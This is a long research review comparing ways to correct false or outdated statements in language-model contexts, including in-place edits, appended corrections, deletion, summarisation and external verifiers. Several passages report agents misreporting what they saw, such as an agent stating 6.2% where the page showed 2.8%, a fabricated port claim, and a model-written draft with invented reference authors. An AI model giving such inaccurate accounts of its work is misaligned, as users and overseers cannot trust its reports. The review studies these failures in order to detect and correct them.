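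These scores are little evidence of how best to correct a false statement. Shen and colleagues removed the router and the refactorer in turn and found that both mattered, but they did not test fact rectification without the other five operations or compare it with appending the same corrections. Two of the operations themselves add a guiding thought or a reminder to the end of the context. ACR's gains could therefore come from shorter histories or better reminders as much as from corrected facts.

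### The argument in four premises

The case for rewriting therefore has to rest on other evidence. It has four premises:

1. A false or outdated statement in the context makes later errors more likely.
2. After an appended correction, the old statement still has this effect.
3. Replacing the statement removes the effect.
4. The replacement is right, and the repair covers the dependent text.

If all four hold, a model should make fewer errors after a rewrite than after an appended correction.

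The first premise has good experimental support. In the running-sum test, models did worse when the experimenters put more wrong replies in the history, although Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not.

The second depends on the model and the task. Outdated details still led small models to make many wrong searches, but a single appended change did not hurt the performance of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, and rewriting can improve almost nothing in such cases.

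The third is partly true by construction, because a model can't copy or attend to words that are no longer there. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) relies on the same fact when a person edits a model's answer and the model continues from the corrected text. Unlike an appended message, an edit also makes the model process all the text after it again, so the model's internal states for those later words no longer build on the old statement. But the later words stay the same until somebody changes them, and the model's weights may still favour the old value.

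The fourth premise isn't about the model that reads the context at all. It depends on the verifier, which has to find the error, and on the rewriter, which has to produce the right replacement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured these two abilities separately in an assistant that stores conclusions about a person, such as who their important contacts are. When the underlying records or definitions change, some stored conclusions become wrong. Let m be the share of these that the assistant fails to notice, r the share of its new conclusions that are right, and a the share of the unnoticed ones that it nevertheless answers correctly. Then

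accuracy after the change = (1 − m) · r + m · a.

The average gain from noticing one more change is therefore r − a, which can be zero or negative if the rewriter is poor. This happened with Qwen3.5-9B when the person redefined a term such as "important contact". An assistant that noticed none of the redefinitions got 7.5% of the affected conclusions right, while one that noticed nearly all of them and had the model work out new conclusions got 6.7% right.

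How accurately a model updates a statement depends heavily on the kind of statement. After the records changed, Qwen3.5-9B correctly updated 89.1% of the affected facts that it could mostly read straight from a record, such as a person's employer, but only 16.3% of those it had to compute from many records. None of the four open models that Xu and colleagues tested got more than 25% of the computed facts right after any kind of change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right when it saw every relevant record, but 50.0% when it saw only a selection of up to 6,000 tokens. Having Qwen3.5-9B write a small program to do the computation also closed most of the gap.

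By this standard, the port is easy to fix because the command prints the number. A budget total or a conclusion drawn from twenty log files is much harder to fix, and in those cases a rewriter may replace one false claim with another.

### Deleting, rolling back or summarising instead

Rewriting requires knowing the right value, so deletion is attractive when only the wrong one can be identified. But deletion is harmful if the deleted text turns out to be correct. Morosini and colleagues measured this harm in games of Twenty Questions, in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and sometimes misinterpreted the answers. After a wrong guess, a separate program rated how likely each earlier interpretation was to be wrong. It could then leave an interpretation alone, check it with the user or delete it.

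The model needed another 8.1 turns on average, counting questions, checks and wrong guesses, when the program chose among these options according to its confidence. It needed 11.1 when the program always deleted suspected errors, and 41.8 when it restarted the game. With 200 bird species to choose from and errors the researchers planted, the averages were 20.5, 217.0 and 428.4, in the same order. But in a test with bookings and similar requests, always deleting worked best, probably because one question was enough to recover a lost detail.

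None of these strategies replaced a wrong interpretation with the right one. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong, the opposite answer must be right, but the researchers deliberately did not use this fact. A rewriter could have kept that information, so the experiment may understate what selective repair can achieve.

Starting again is the extreme form of rolling back. A rollback makes most sense when nearly everything after the error depends on it, as in a proof that goes wrong in its second line. When most of the later work is sound, rewriting preserves more of it than a rollback does, if the repair finds the parts that depend on the error.

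Summarising the whole history can also correct a false statement, if the model that writes the summary notices it. But each summary may also lose other information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called context collapse in an agent that kept a list of lessons from earlier AppWorld tasks and had a model rewrite the whole list after each step. At step 60, the list was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the list to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no list.

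This is a single case, and the lost text was useful advice rather than a trace containing errors, but it shows that one careless rewrite can undo much earlier work. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues store the lessons as separate numbered entries. A model proposes changes to individual entries, and ordinary code merges them into the list. In their main tests with DeepSeek-V3.1, this system averaged 59.5% on AppWorld, compared with 51.9% for the method that rewrote the whole list, although the two also differed in other ways.

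Fact rectification, as the formula defines it, has the same protection because units that pass the check stay unchanged. ACR's published prompts remove that protection because they have the refactorer output the entire history again, even to correct one fact, and its general instructions ask for "meaningful compression". It would be safer if the rewriter output only the replacement for step 3 and a program copied the other steps from the original.

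## Does rewriting in place beat appending when the two are compared?

In most direct comparisons so far, models do better when someone rewrites the faulty text in place than when someone appends a correction. The advantage ranges from more than 25 percentage points in one small model to less than two in some tests of larger ones. Part of the advantage comes from showing the model a repaired version of its text, which doesn't require deleting the original.

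The most detailed test is *In-Place Feedback*. Youngbin Choi, Minjong Lee and colleagues posted it in October 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### A message or an edit

In this test, a model answers a question and shows its working. If the answer is wrong, the model gets help and tries again, for several rounds. The researchers compared three kinds of help:

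- With multi-turn feedback, a new message explains the mistake and the model writes a whole new answer. All earlier answers and messages stay in the context, so this is an appended correction.
- With in-place feedback, an editor changes the wrong passage inside the model's last answer and deletes the later text that depends on it. The model then continues from the edited passage, as if it had written the correct version itself.
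- With memory-based feedback, each round starts with a fresh context that holds only the question, the latest answer and the three most recent messages about mistakes.

One problem is to find the value of $10,000 after six months at 4% a year and another six months at 5%, with interest added twice a year. The model had written that the first six months contain 6/2 = 3 interest periods. The editor changed this to one period and deleted everything after it. The model continued from there and reached the right amount, $10,455.

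The questions came from five benchmarks: MATH-hard (500 competition problems), MMLU-Pro (493 questions on many subjects), GPQA (126 graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and ZebraLogic (573 logic puzzles). Three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, received up to nine rounds of help, and two larger ones, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, received up to four.

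Programs simulated the user. On most tasks, GPT-5 mini was given the correct answer, and it pointed out the earliest serious mistake and suggested a fix without revealing the answer. On ZebraLogic, a solver listed up to four wrong entries per round with their correct values. For in-place feedback, GPT-5 mini also turned each comment into an edit. The comparison therefore starts after a well-informed checker has found the error, so it doesn't test how either method handles errors that nobody has pointed out. In the port example, it would start at step 15, once the list of open ports has appeared.

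In-place feedback beat both alternatives in almost every combination of model and task. The main exception was Llama-3.1-70B on ZebraLogic when the solver identified only two wrong entries per round. The model solved 49.2% of the puzzles with feedback in messages and 47.5% with in-place edits.

The advantage was smaller in the larger models. This table shows accuracy on GPQA after four rounds of help, the last round where all five models can be compared.

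| Model | Messages | Edits in place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.1% | 38.9% | 23.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5% | 51.6% | 11.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% | 43.7% | 16.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.6% | 58.7% | 7.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 53.2% | 2.4 points |

For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is three questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that the large models had little room to improve and were already good at following instructions. The first explanation fits MATH-hard, where Gemma-3-27B reached 91.0% with messages alone, but not GPQA, where both large models still got about half the questions wrong.

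The two methods also differed little with only one correction. After one round on MATH-hard, Llama-3.1-70B had solved 52.6% of the problems with appended messages and 53.6% with edits, and Gemma-3-27B had solved 86.6% and 87.2%. Most of the gap appeared over repeated rounds, as failed attempts accumulated in the context with appended messages but not in the edited one.

The scoring may favour edits somewhat. Accuracy is cumulative, which normally means a problem counts as solved once the model gets it right in any round. This helps a method that makes the model try more varied answers, and returning to a wrong answer later does not lower the score.

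### The repaired text or the missing error?

Appended messages and in-place edits differ in more than one way, so the researchers added a middle condition with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The same editor repaired the answer, but the model received the repaired version in a new user message after the full earlier exchange, so the old error was still in the context. The table shows accuracy in the last round.

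| Test and model | First answer | Message about the error | Repaired answer appended | Repaired in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| GPQA, Gemma | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| MATH-hard, Qwen | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |

On GPQA, much of the gain came from supplying the repaired text, even with the old error still present. Appending the repaired text achieved about two thirds of the in-place edit's improvement over messages for Qwen and nearly all of it for Gemma. With Gemma, editing in place gained only two more questions out of 126.

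Qwen's results on MATH-hard were quite different. It solved 431 of the 500 problems with messages, 429 with the repaired answer appended and 464 with the answer repaired in place. The repaired text did not help while the old version stayed in the context. Gemma's results fell in between, with 414, 423 and 438 in the same order.

The researchers don't explain the difference between the two benchmarks. Perhaps small models often can't turn a comment about graduate-level physics into a correct formula, so it helps them to see the formula already in place. In maths, they may be able to make the correction themselves but then return to the old working.

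The last step of the comparison also changes two things at once. It removes the old error and has the model continue its own answer, while the other conditions have it begin a new one. No condition deleted the earlier exchange and put the repaired answer in a new message, so we can't tell how much of the final gain comes from the deletion.

Context length is a less likely explanation. In the last round on MATH-hard, Qwen read about 13,400 tokens per problem with messages and 1,500 with edits. But with memory-based feedback, which left the faulty answer in the context, it read only 1,100 tokens and its accuracy was 77.4%, well below the 86.2% it reached with messages.

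Another concern is that GPT-5 mini, which wrote the edits, is much stronger than the models it was helping. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, Qwen solved 3 with messages and 14 with edits, so some of the decisive reasoning may have been in the edits. The two conditions compared in the last step used the same editor, so the middle condition resolves this concern where the researchers ran it, but not for the other results.

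### Keeping, accepting and extending corrections

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model ignored a correction or accepted it and then broke something else. ZebraLogic allows a closer look. Each puzzle is a grid with one cell per fact, such as the drink that the person in house 2 prefers, and a program can check every cell. Choi and colleagues compared each answer with the next one using three measures:

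- **Correct content kept:** of the cells that were right, the share that stayed right (the paper's correctness-preserving ratio).
- **Feedback accepted:** of the wrong cells that the feedback named, the share that became right (feedback acceptance ratio).
- **Corrections extended:** of the wrong cells that the feedback did not name, the share that became right (correction through reasoning ratio).

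Suppose 12 of 20 cells are right and the feedback names four of the eight wrong ones. If the next answer keeps 11 of the 12 right cells, fixes three of the four named cells and fixes one of the four unnamed wrong ones, the measures are 0.92, 0.75 and 0.25. The third measure is the most similar to a test of repairing dependent text, because the model has to work out what else changes when one fact does.

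With messages, the small models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout, and Gemma and Llama improved in later rounds. But the models accepted less of the feedback over time, with the sharpest drop between rounds 5 and 9, and the share of unnamed errors they fixed eventually fell below 10%. With edits, the models fixed more of the unnamed errors in every round and accepted more of the feedback in later rounds. They still lost some corrections, because solving these puzzles involves revisiting cells and the models sometimes overwrote a value the editor had just corrected.

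Some of the decline with messages could have happened even if the history did no harm, because the cells that are still wrong after several rounds are probably the hardest ones. To isolate the history's effect, the researchers regenerated each answer with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. The full history helped models keep correct cells, and this benefit grew over the rounds. But it also made Gemma and Llama worse at fixing errors that the feedback hadn't named. Its effect on accepting feedback varied by model.

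The researchers conjecture that copying explains both effects, because a model that tends to repeat its earlier answers will keep both the correct cells and the wrong ones. If so, deleting history would also make a model less likely to keep correct cells. This seems to happen with larger models, as Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B generally kept fewer correct cells with edits than with messages.

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) found a similar benefit of history in a different task, in which models had to carry a change through a document they had produced over a conversation. GPT-5.4 mini completed 90.7% of the revisions when it saw only the finished document and 93.0% when it also saw the conversation. For Qwen3.5-122B, the figures were 81.7% and 90.3%. The conversation contained information about how parts of the document depended on each other, only some of which was clear from the document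 alone.

Deleting history can also stop a model from repeating an error without leading it to the right answer. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested a GLM model at 60 points where it kept repeating the same error. The model received the same draft and feedback with and without the earlier rounds. It escaped the repeated error in 66.7% of cases without the earlier rounds and 10.0% with the full history, but no more than 5% of attempts succeeded in any condition.

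### Poor edits and human editors

The automatic editor in *In-Place Feedback* was often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 40.6% of the edits for Gemma-3-4B appropriate on MATH-hard and 53.9% on ZebraLogic. On MATH-hard, a further 33.4% dealt with only part of the feedback, and 18.2% deleted valid reasoning. On ZebraLogic, the most common fault was leaving behind text that depended on the error, which happened in 39.9% of cases.

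The researchers conclude that their results understate what a careful human editor could achieve. That seems reasonable, since edits won despite these faults. The high failure rate is also a reason for caution about automatic systems, because GPT-5 mini made these mistakes even though the answers were short and a comment identified where the error was.

Edits still did better than messages when the checker only identified what was wrong and the model had to find the right value itself. On GPQA, Qwen ended with 29 correct answers out of 126 with edits and 20 with messages, while Gemma ended with 19 and 14. Removing an error can therefore help even when the correct value is unknown, although both methods did far worse than they did with full feedback.

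Choi and colleagues tested the two methods with 15 people who had each written at least one research paper in English. Gemma-3-27B summarised part of a paper that the participant knew well, and the participant improved the summary by sending messages, by editing in place, or by mixing the two freely. Participants then rated each method from 1 to 10 on satisfaction with the result, fatigue, and three questions that mirror the ZebraLogic measures.

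Editing scored higher than sending messages on all five, with the largest difference in fatigue, and the mixture scored highest on all five. Participants complained that after a message the model changed parts they hadn't mentioned or undid earlier corrections, so they had to reread the whole summary. Messages were more useful when participants knew what they wanted but not how to word it. Participants commonly restructured the summary with messages and then edited the details. This division of labour is sensible, but the study measured people's impressions, not the accuracy of the summaries.

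Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, tested a version in which the user describes a change, such as replacing 2021 with 2022 in an earlier question, and Gemini 2.5 rewrites the whole conversation, including its own later replies. Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried this and an ordinary chat on three tasks. They preferred the rewritten history on every measure, including how clear the current assumptions were and how easily they could apply corrections.

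One of the questions was whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which is true of a rewritten history almost by definition. Barry and Hines did not test whether later answers were more accurate. They note that ChatGPT and Claude let users edit any of their earlier messages, but that doing so starts a new branch of the conversation and doesn't revise the messages that follow.

### Repairing a model's reasoning

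A false claim can also enter the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested what happens when the evidence changes after a model has finished reasoning but before it answers. In one example, the model reasons from a passage with an altered birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, then receives the original passage before it answers.

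The researchers compared two ways of producing the answer. In the first, called continuation, the model has the new evidence in its prompt and answers directly after its old reasoning. In the second, a new request contains the question, the old reasoning and then the new evidence. On questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts, the models followed the new evidence this often:

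| Model | Continuation | New request |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% |

The old reasoning was word for word the same in both columns, so the harm from a stale conclusion depends heavily on how the program presents it. For Gemma and Qwen, most of the difference came from the order of the evidence and the old reasoning. When the new request listed the evidence first and the old reasoning last, Gemma followed the evidence 36.4 percentage points less often and Qwen 31.3 points less often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, followed the evidence in only 58.4% of cases even with a new request.

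These results also bear on the in-place edits in Choi and colleagues' test. A model that continues its own text tends to go along with it, which hurts when the text is wrong but helps once somebody has corrected it. Some of the benefit of editing in place may therefore come from having the model continue the corrected text, and not from the absence of the old error.

Li and colleagues then compared two repairs directly. They took questions that gpt-oss-20b had answered wrongly both ways because its reasoning drew only on irrelevant paragraphs. They either supplied the right paragraphs alongside the old reasoning or had the model write new reasoning from the right paragraphs without seeing the old reasoning. The table shows the share of errors each repair fixed on HotpotQA.

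| Repair | Continuation | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Right evidence beside the old reasoning | 4.1% | 32.4% |
| New reasoning written from the right evidence | 49.8% | 49.7% |

Across all models and both benchmarks, replacing the reasoning repaired 42.6% to 61.0% of such errors. Adding evidence beside the old reasoning repaired at most 22.9% with continuation and at most 48.9% with a new request. These results strongly support replacing faulty reasoning, but the replacement was a fresh start rather than a local edit, so it is closer to rolling back than to fact rectification.

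Another result from the same work favours appending. Telling Qwen3-14B to check its old reasoning against the evidence did not help. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of cases with the instruction and 14.1% without it. But when the model reasoned again, with its old reasoning shown as notes that might be outdated or wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases. It had been right 90.2% of the time when it first reasoned from the same evidence, so the old text lowered accuracy only a little. Reasoning again took about twice as many generated tokens. For models that reason before every step, an appended correction may therefore work nearly as well as a rewrite, at least on short questions with one clear conflict.

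The position of the error within the reasoning also matters. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the last line alone gave accuracy within two points of the whole text. Correcting a step in the middle but leaving the old conclusion in place would probably achieve little.

### Local edits by an automatic editor

*Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a local repair. A reasoning model judges whether a public claim is true, and a second model with access to the published fact-check comments on its reasoning. An editor then changes or removes individual steps and adds guidance at the end, and the first model continues from the edited reasoning. In the comparison condition, the first model receives the same kind of comments in messages instead.

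With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, editing had F1 scores 4 points higher than dialogue on both sets of claims (28 against 24 and 32 against 28, out of 100). The 95% confidence interval for each difference includes zero, so the differences could be due to chance. The gap was 8 points on one set with a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 2 points with a 70-billion-parameter model and with GLM-5.2, a recent large model. When the editor could add guidance but not remove or change anything, the scores fell by only 1 to 2 points, so most of the advantage over dialogue in this test didn't depend on removing the error.

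Sahnan and colleagues also offer a proof that editing is better. Let L(s) be the expected error of a verdict based on context s, and let L* be the lowest error that any context without the faulty passage can achieve. They assume that as long as the passage remains in the context and has some influence,

L(s) ≥ L* + β, with β > 0.

A message can't remove the passage, so dialogue can never get below L* + β, however informative the message is, whereas an edit can reach L*. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that β is above zero. The experiments test whether this holds for a given model and task, and for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 with a single change, β seems to be close to zero. The proof also concerns the best possible edit, which a real editor may not find.

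### When the model writes the error again

In preliminary experiments for *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw removed errors return. After they corrected the second step of a solution, a model could still generate the same wrong third and fourth steps, because the unchanged question and first step still made them likely.

To fix this, they made the edited text look less like the original. Their program highlights the edit, hides numbers in the surrounding text and removes most of what followed the error. Another model then rewords the result, which goes into a new prompt with the question. Using a new prompt also means the method can be used with closed models. Choi and colleagues say that most commercial providers don't offer the interface needed to continue a half-finished answer. They tested only open models for this reason and because they lacked computing power.

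On difficult exam questions, one round of help produced these accuracies:

| Model | Dialogue | Edited reasoning in a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 77.2% | 83.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 80.5% | 84.7% |

The gains of 4 to 7 points are consistent, but it is unclear how much comes from editing. In a further test by Zhou and colleagues, removing the text processing reduced the share of targeted steps the model corrected by 23.3%, and removing the rewording reduced it by 17.6%. Replacing the editable answer with three rounds of conversation history reduced it by only 10.9%. All three closed models are also several generations old by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

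The same problem arises in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), which uses edits to teach models to follow instructions about how they reason, such as to reason in Chinese. If the model's next token after an edit matches the original text, the program lengthens the edit token by token until the model's next token differs. It also repeats the edits until the model keeps to the instruction. A rewriter could use the same test after correcting a false claim, by letting the model continue briefly and checking whether the old value returns.

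How far back the repair reaches also matters. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a program kept the first 75% of a wrong solution to a competition problem and had the model write the rest again. The model typically continued with similar wrong reasoning, sometimes reaching a different wrong answer. The flaw was usually in the kept part, so a new ending couldn't remove it.

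### Edits far back in an agent's trace

These comparisons all edit a single answer, a stretch of reasoning or a short chat, not a long agent trace, and in most of them the model resumes right where the edit ends. In the port example, the faulty line is twelve steps back, tool results and files lie in between, and the model begins a new step after the repair. The advantage Choi and colleagues found in having the model continue a corrected sentence may not carry over to that situation. A new step also lets a reasoning model think again, which made an old conclusion much less harmful in Li and colleagues' test.

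The missing experiment would take agent runs that contain a known false claim and continue each one in three ways: with an appended correction, with the trace and files fully repaired, and with the files repaired but the old trace left in view beside a corrected version. The third condition would be the agent equivalent of the middle condition in the exam-question experiment. If it performed as well as the full repair, developers could keep the original record and get most of the benefit.

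## How can an external verifier find the faulty statement?

A verifier has to find the faulty statement and give the rewriter its location and the evidence against it. Without that evidence, the rewriter has to guess the replacement.

The check should draw on something the model lacked when it wrote the statement. If the model guessed port 8080 because that is a common default, asking it ten more times may well produce 8080 ten times. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) points out that disagreement between repeated samples can expose a problem, but agreement isn't independent confirmation. A check can bring in new information, such as the configuration file, or a new viewpoint, such as that of a reader who hasn't seen the conversation that led to the mistake.

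### Reviewing in a fresh session

Starting a new session is an easy way to get a new viewpoint. If Tsui's blind spot is the problem, this should help, because the model then sees the text as somebody else's. Song (2026) tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model produced 30 pieces of work (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, and a program matched its reports to the planted errors.

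| Review | What the reviewer could read | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same session | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

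In the first version of the paper, Song concluded that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. The second version keeps only the result that a fresh session beats a second review in the same session. The fresh session's lead over a single review in the same session could be due to chance. The conclusions changed because the second version excludes one run, in which Song couldn't confirm that the recorded findings were the model's unedited output. With that run included, all three differences would be statistically significant.

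Language may also have affected the comparison. The works were in Korean and the original sessions used Korean, but the fresh sessions reviewed the works in English. English might help the model reason, but the matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct reports in English.

The best condition found only about a quarter of the errors. A fresh session removes the history but adds no facts, as Song's own paper illustrates. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft. A later one that focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. The published version still credited Tsui with finding that the blind spot grows from 45.2% to 79.2% on harder tasks. Those figures aren't in Tsui's paper, and Song removed them after checking every citation against its source.

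### Checking a text claim by claim

A program can check text against sources more easily if it treats each claim separately, because one sentence can contain a true claim and a false one. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker called FactReasoner for this. The last column of the table applies FactReasoner's steps to the port example, with the project's own files as the source.

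| Step | What the program does | Port example |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A model divides the text into short statements with one fact each | "It is written in Python and listens on 8080" becomes two claims |
| Make self-contained | A model replaces pronouns and incomplete names | "It" becomes "the inventory service" |
| Retrieve | A model writes a search query for each claim, and the program collects passages | The program finds the configuration file |
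| Score | A model judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither | The file contradicts the port claim |
| Return | The program passes on the doubtful claims, with the linked passages for those it rates false | "Listens on 8080" goes to the rewriter with the line that sets 9090 |

FactReasoner starts each claim at a probability of 0.5 and combines the judgements in a probabilistic model. A claim above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one at exactly 0.5 as unverified. A simplified version, in which every passage is fully reliable and independent of the others, shows how the evidence adds up. If the scoring model gives each relation a probability p, then

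odds that the claim is true = product of p/(1 − p) for each supporting passage × product of (1 − p)/p for each contradicting passage.

Suppose the configuration file contradicts "port 8080" with p = 0.9. The odds are 1 to 9, so the claim has a 10% chance of being true. If three old tutorials each support 8080 with p = 0.7, the odds become (1/9) × (7/3)³ ≈ 1.4, or about 59%, and the false claim passes. Huang warns that several retrieved copies may come from a single article, in which case the three tutorials are one piece of evidence. FactReasoner's full model can give less reliable sources a lower weight, but someone has to identify those sources.

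The program sends its findings to a model that rewrites the whole answer. It repeats the process until the share of supported claims reaches a target or stops improving. To edit the answer in place, a program would also have to record which words each claim came from, because the claims have been reworded to stand alone and no longer match the original text.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built a benchmark, VELI5, from questions on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of its 17,522 answers are the forum's top-voted ones, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The researchers tested 200 answers, and the table shows the average share of claims that FactReasoner rated as supported before correction, after correction, and after the same model rewrote the answer from its own knowledge.

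| Model | Before | FactCorrector | Own knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 97% | 95% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70% | 93% | 91% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 84% | 72% |

Retrieval made a large difference only for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers suggest that the other models may have seen similar Reddit discussions in training. The scores are also less reliable than they look, because FactReasoner both guided the corrections and graded them, using the same language model for both. In the "before" column, the same 200 answers score anywhere from 62% to 78%, depending on the model. Deleting a doubtful claim also raises the score, even if the claim was true.

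The results were less favorable in a small human evaluation of 30 corrected answers. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims and preserved 60.9% of the correct ones, but failed to preserve another 27.7% of the correct claims. Some of this loss may occur because the correcting model regenerates the whole answer.

A model has to compare claims with passages, so the amount of computation grows quickly. An answer with 20 claims and 50 passages can require about 1,000 comparisons, and an agent trace may contain far more claims.

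### Comparing an agent's statements with what it saw

An agent trace already contains much of the evidence needed to check a statement. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which uses screenshots as evidence when judging runs of agents that operate a web browser. One task was to look up an image-captioning model and report notable performance results. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on a standard measure, but reported 6.2% in its answer.

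This error is easy to overlook because the agent visited the right page and gave a plausible number. The Universal Verifier looks for such errors in several steps:

1. From the task alone, a model writes a list of criteria for success. It doesn't see the run, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent happened to do.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant ones.
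3. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots.
4. A model scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the scores can reveal a false statement, and the screenshots take precedence.
5. Further checks look for side effects that the user didn't ask for, decide whether the run achieved the goal, and identify the type and step of each failure.

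Choosing screenshots for each criterion lets a verifier see evidence from the middle of a long run. Other verifiers give a model either dozens of images at once or only the last few. However, the method takes many model calls, such as 65 for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

Rosset and colleagues distinguish three kinds of faulty statements. In a contradiction, the screenshots show something different from the statement, as with the 6.2%. In a fabrication, no evidence supports the statement. In an omission, the agent didn't check everything it needed to, as when it names the best ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions. In the false version of the port example, step 3 is a fabrication, since the agent never opened the configuration file. A verifier that compares statements with observations could flag that step before the script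 fails.

The verifier also evaluates each step by the information the agent had at the time, so one early mistake doesn't count against every later step. This helps find the original error, but not the text that depends on it.

The researchers measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. On whether a run achieved its goal, the verifier, running on GPT-5.2, had a kappa with human judges of 0.64 on 140 runs and 0.58 on another 106. At least two people judged each of the 106 runs, and their kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57.

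That conclusion needs qualifying. The lead author developed the verifier on the set of 140 runs, which favours the verifier on that set. On the other set, the kappa of 0.58 is based on verdicts that the human judges gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Their initial, independent verdicts gave a kappa of only 0.39. After reading the verifier's reasons, the judges changed 34 verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

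Some of these changes were clearly right. One judge had accepted a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the filters correctly, but a cheaper car was still visible in the results. Other judges may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish that deference from justified changes.

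The Universal Verifier is strict. It passed 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, but it also rejected 32% and 31% of the successful ones. If used to find faulty statements, it would miss few of them but flag many correct ones, and a system that rewrites whatever the verifier rejects could then introduce errors into correct text.

### Why a stale claim passes these checks

In the stale version of the port example, the statement at step 3 matches what the agent read in the configuration file, so comparing the two never shows that the statement is out of date, even at step 30. Huang similarly distinguishes an answer that is faithful to a passage from one that is true today, since a passage may name a former officeholder. The verifier therefore needs a way to tell when to check again.

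Timestamps give a verifier a starting point for finding outdated statements. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use them. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which a user asks about something an earlier tool call had covered, and varied how much time had passed. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the models matched these judgments about as often as they would have by guessing. With timestamps, no model exceeded 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Prompting helped most models only a little, while training on the task was more promising.

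Having the surrounding program enforce an expiry rule therefore seems safer than relying on the model's sense of time. A share price might expire after a minute and a published specification after a year. But an expired claim isn't necessarily false. A port number can change a minute after the agent reads it or stay the same for a decade, so the program should send an expired claim back to the verifier rather than straight to the rewriter.

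Rereading the source is more reliable. Coding agents already do this often. *CORVUS* (2026) found that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 (26%) were repeats, and it proposes attaching a current copy of the files to every prompt instead. A program can also compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and compare it with an earlier one. If the hash is unchanged, so is the file. Counting file events is less reliable. In a case from *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), an agent reread an unchanged file, and the system recorded this as a new version and wrongly marked five tool outputs as stale.

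A verifier can also check a statement by rerunning the tool it came from, if that tool only reads data, as a command that lists open ports does. Repeating a payment or another action that changes something is not safe, so the verifier needs a separate query, such as a request for the payment's status.

Agents rarely recheck the standing instructions that a program loads at the start of every session. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a tool for building web pages, one instruction file continued to specify version 18 for 13 days. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes this case and tests a remedy. In one example, the instructions specified one way of recording messages and the existing code used another. The agent noticed the conflict but followed the outdated instructions. With one sentence added to the prompt,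 it followed the code and listed the conflicts it had found, so people could see which lines to update.

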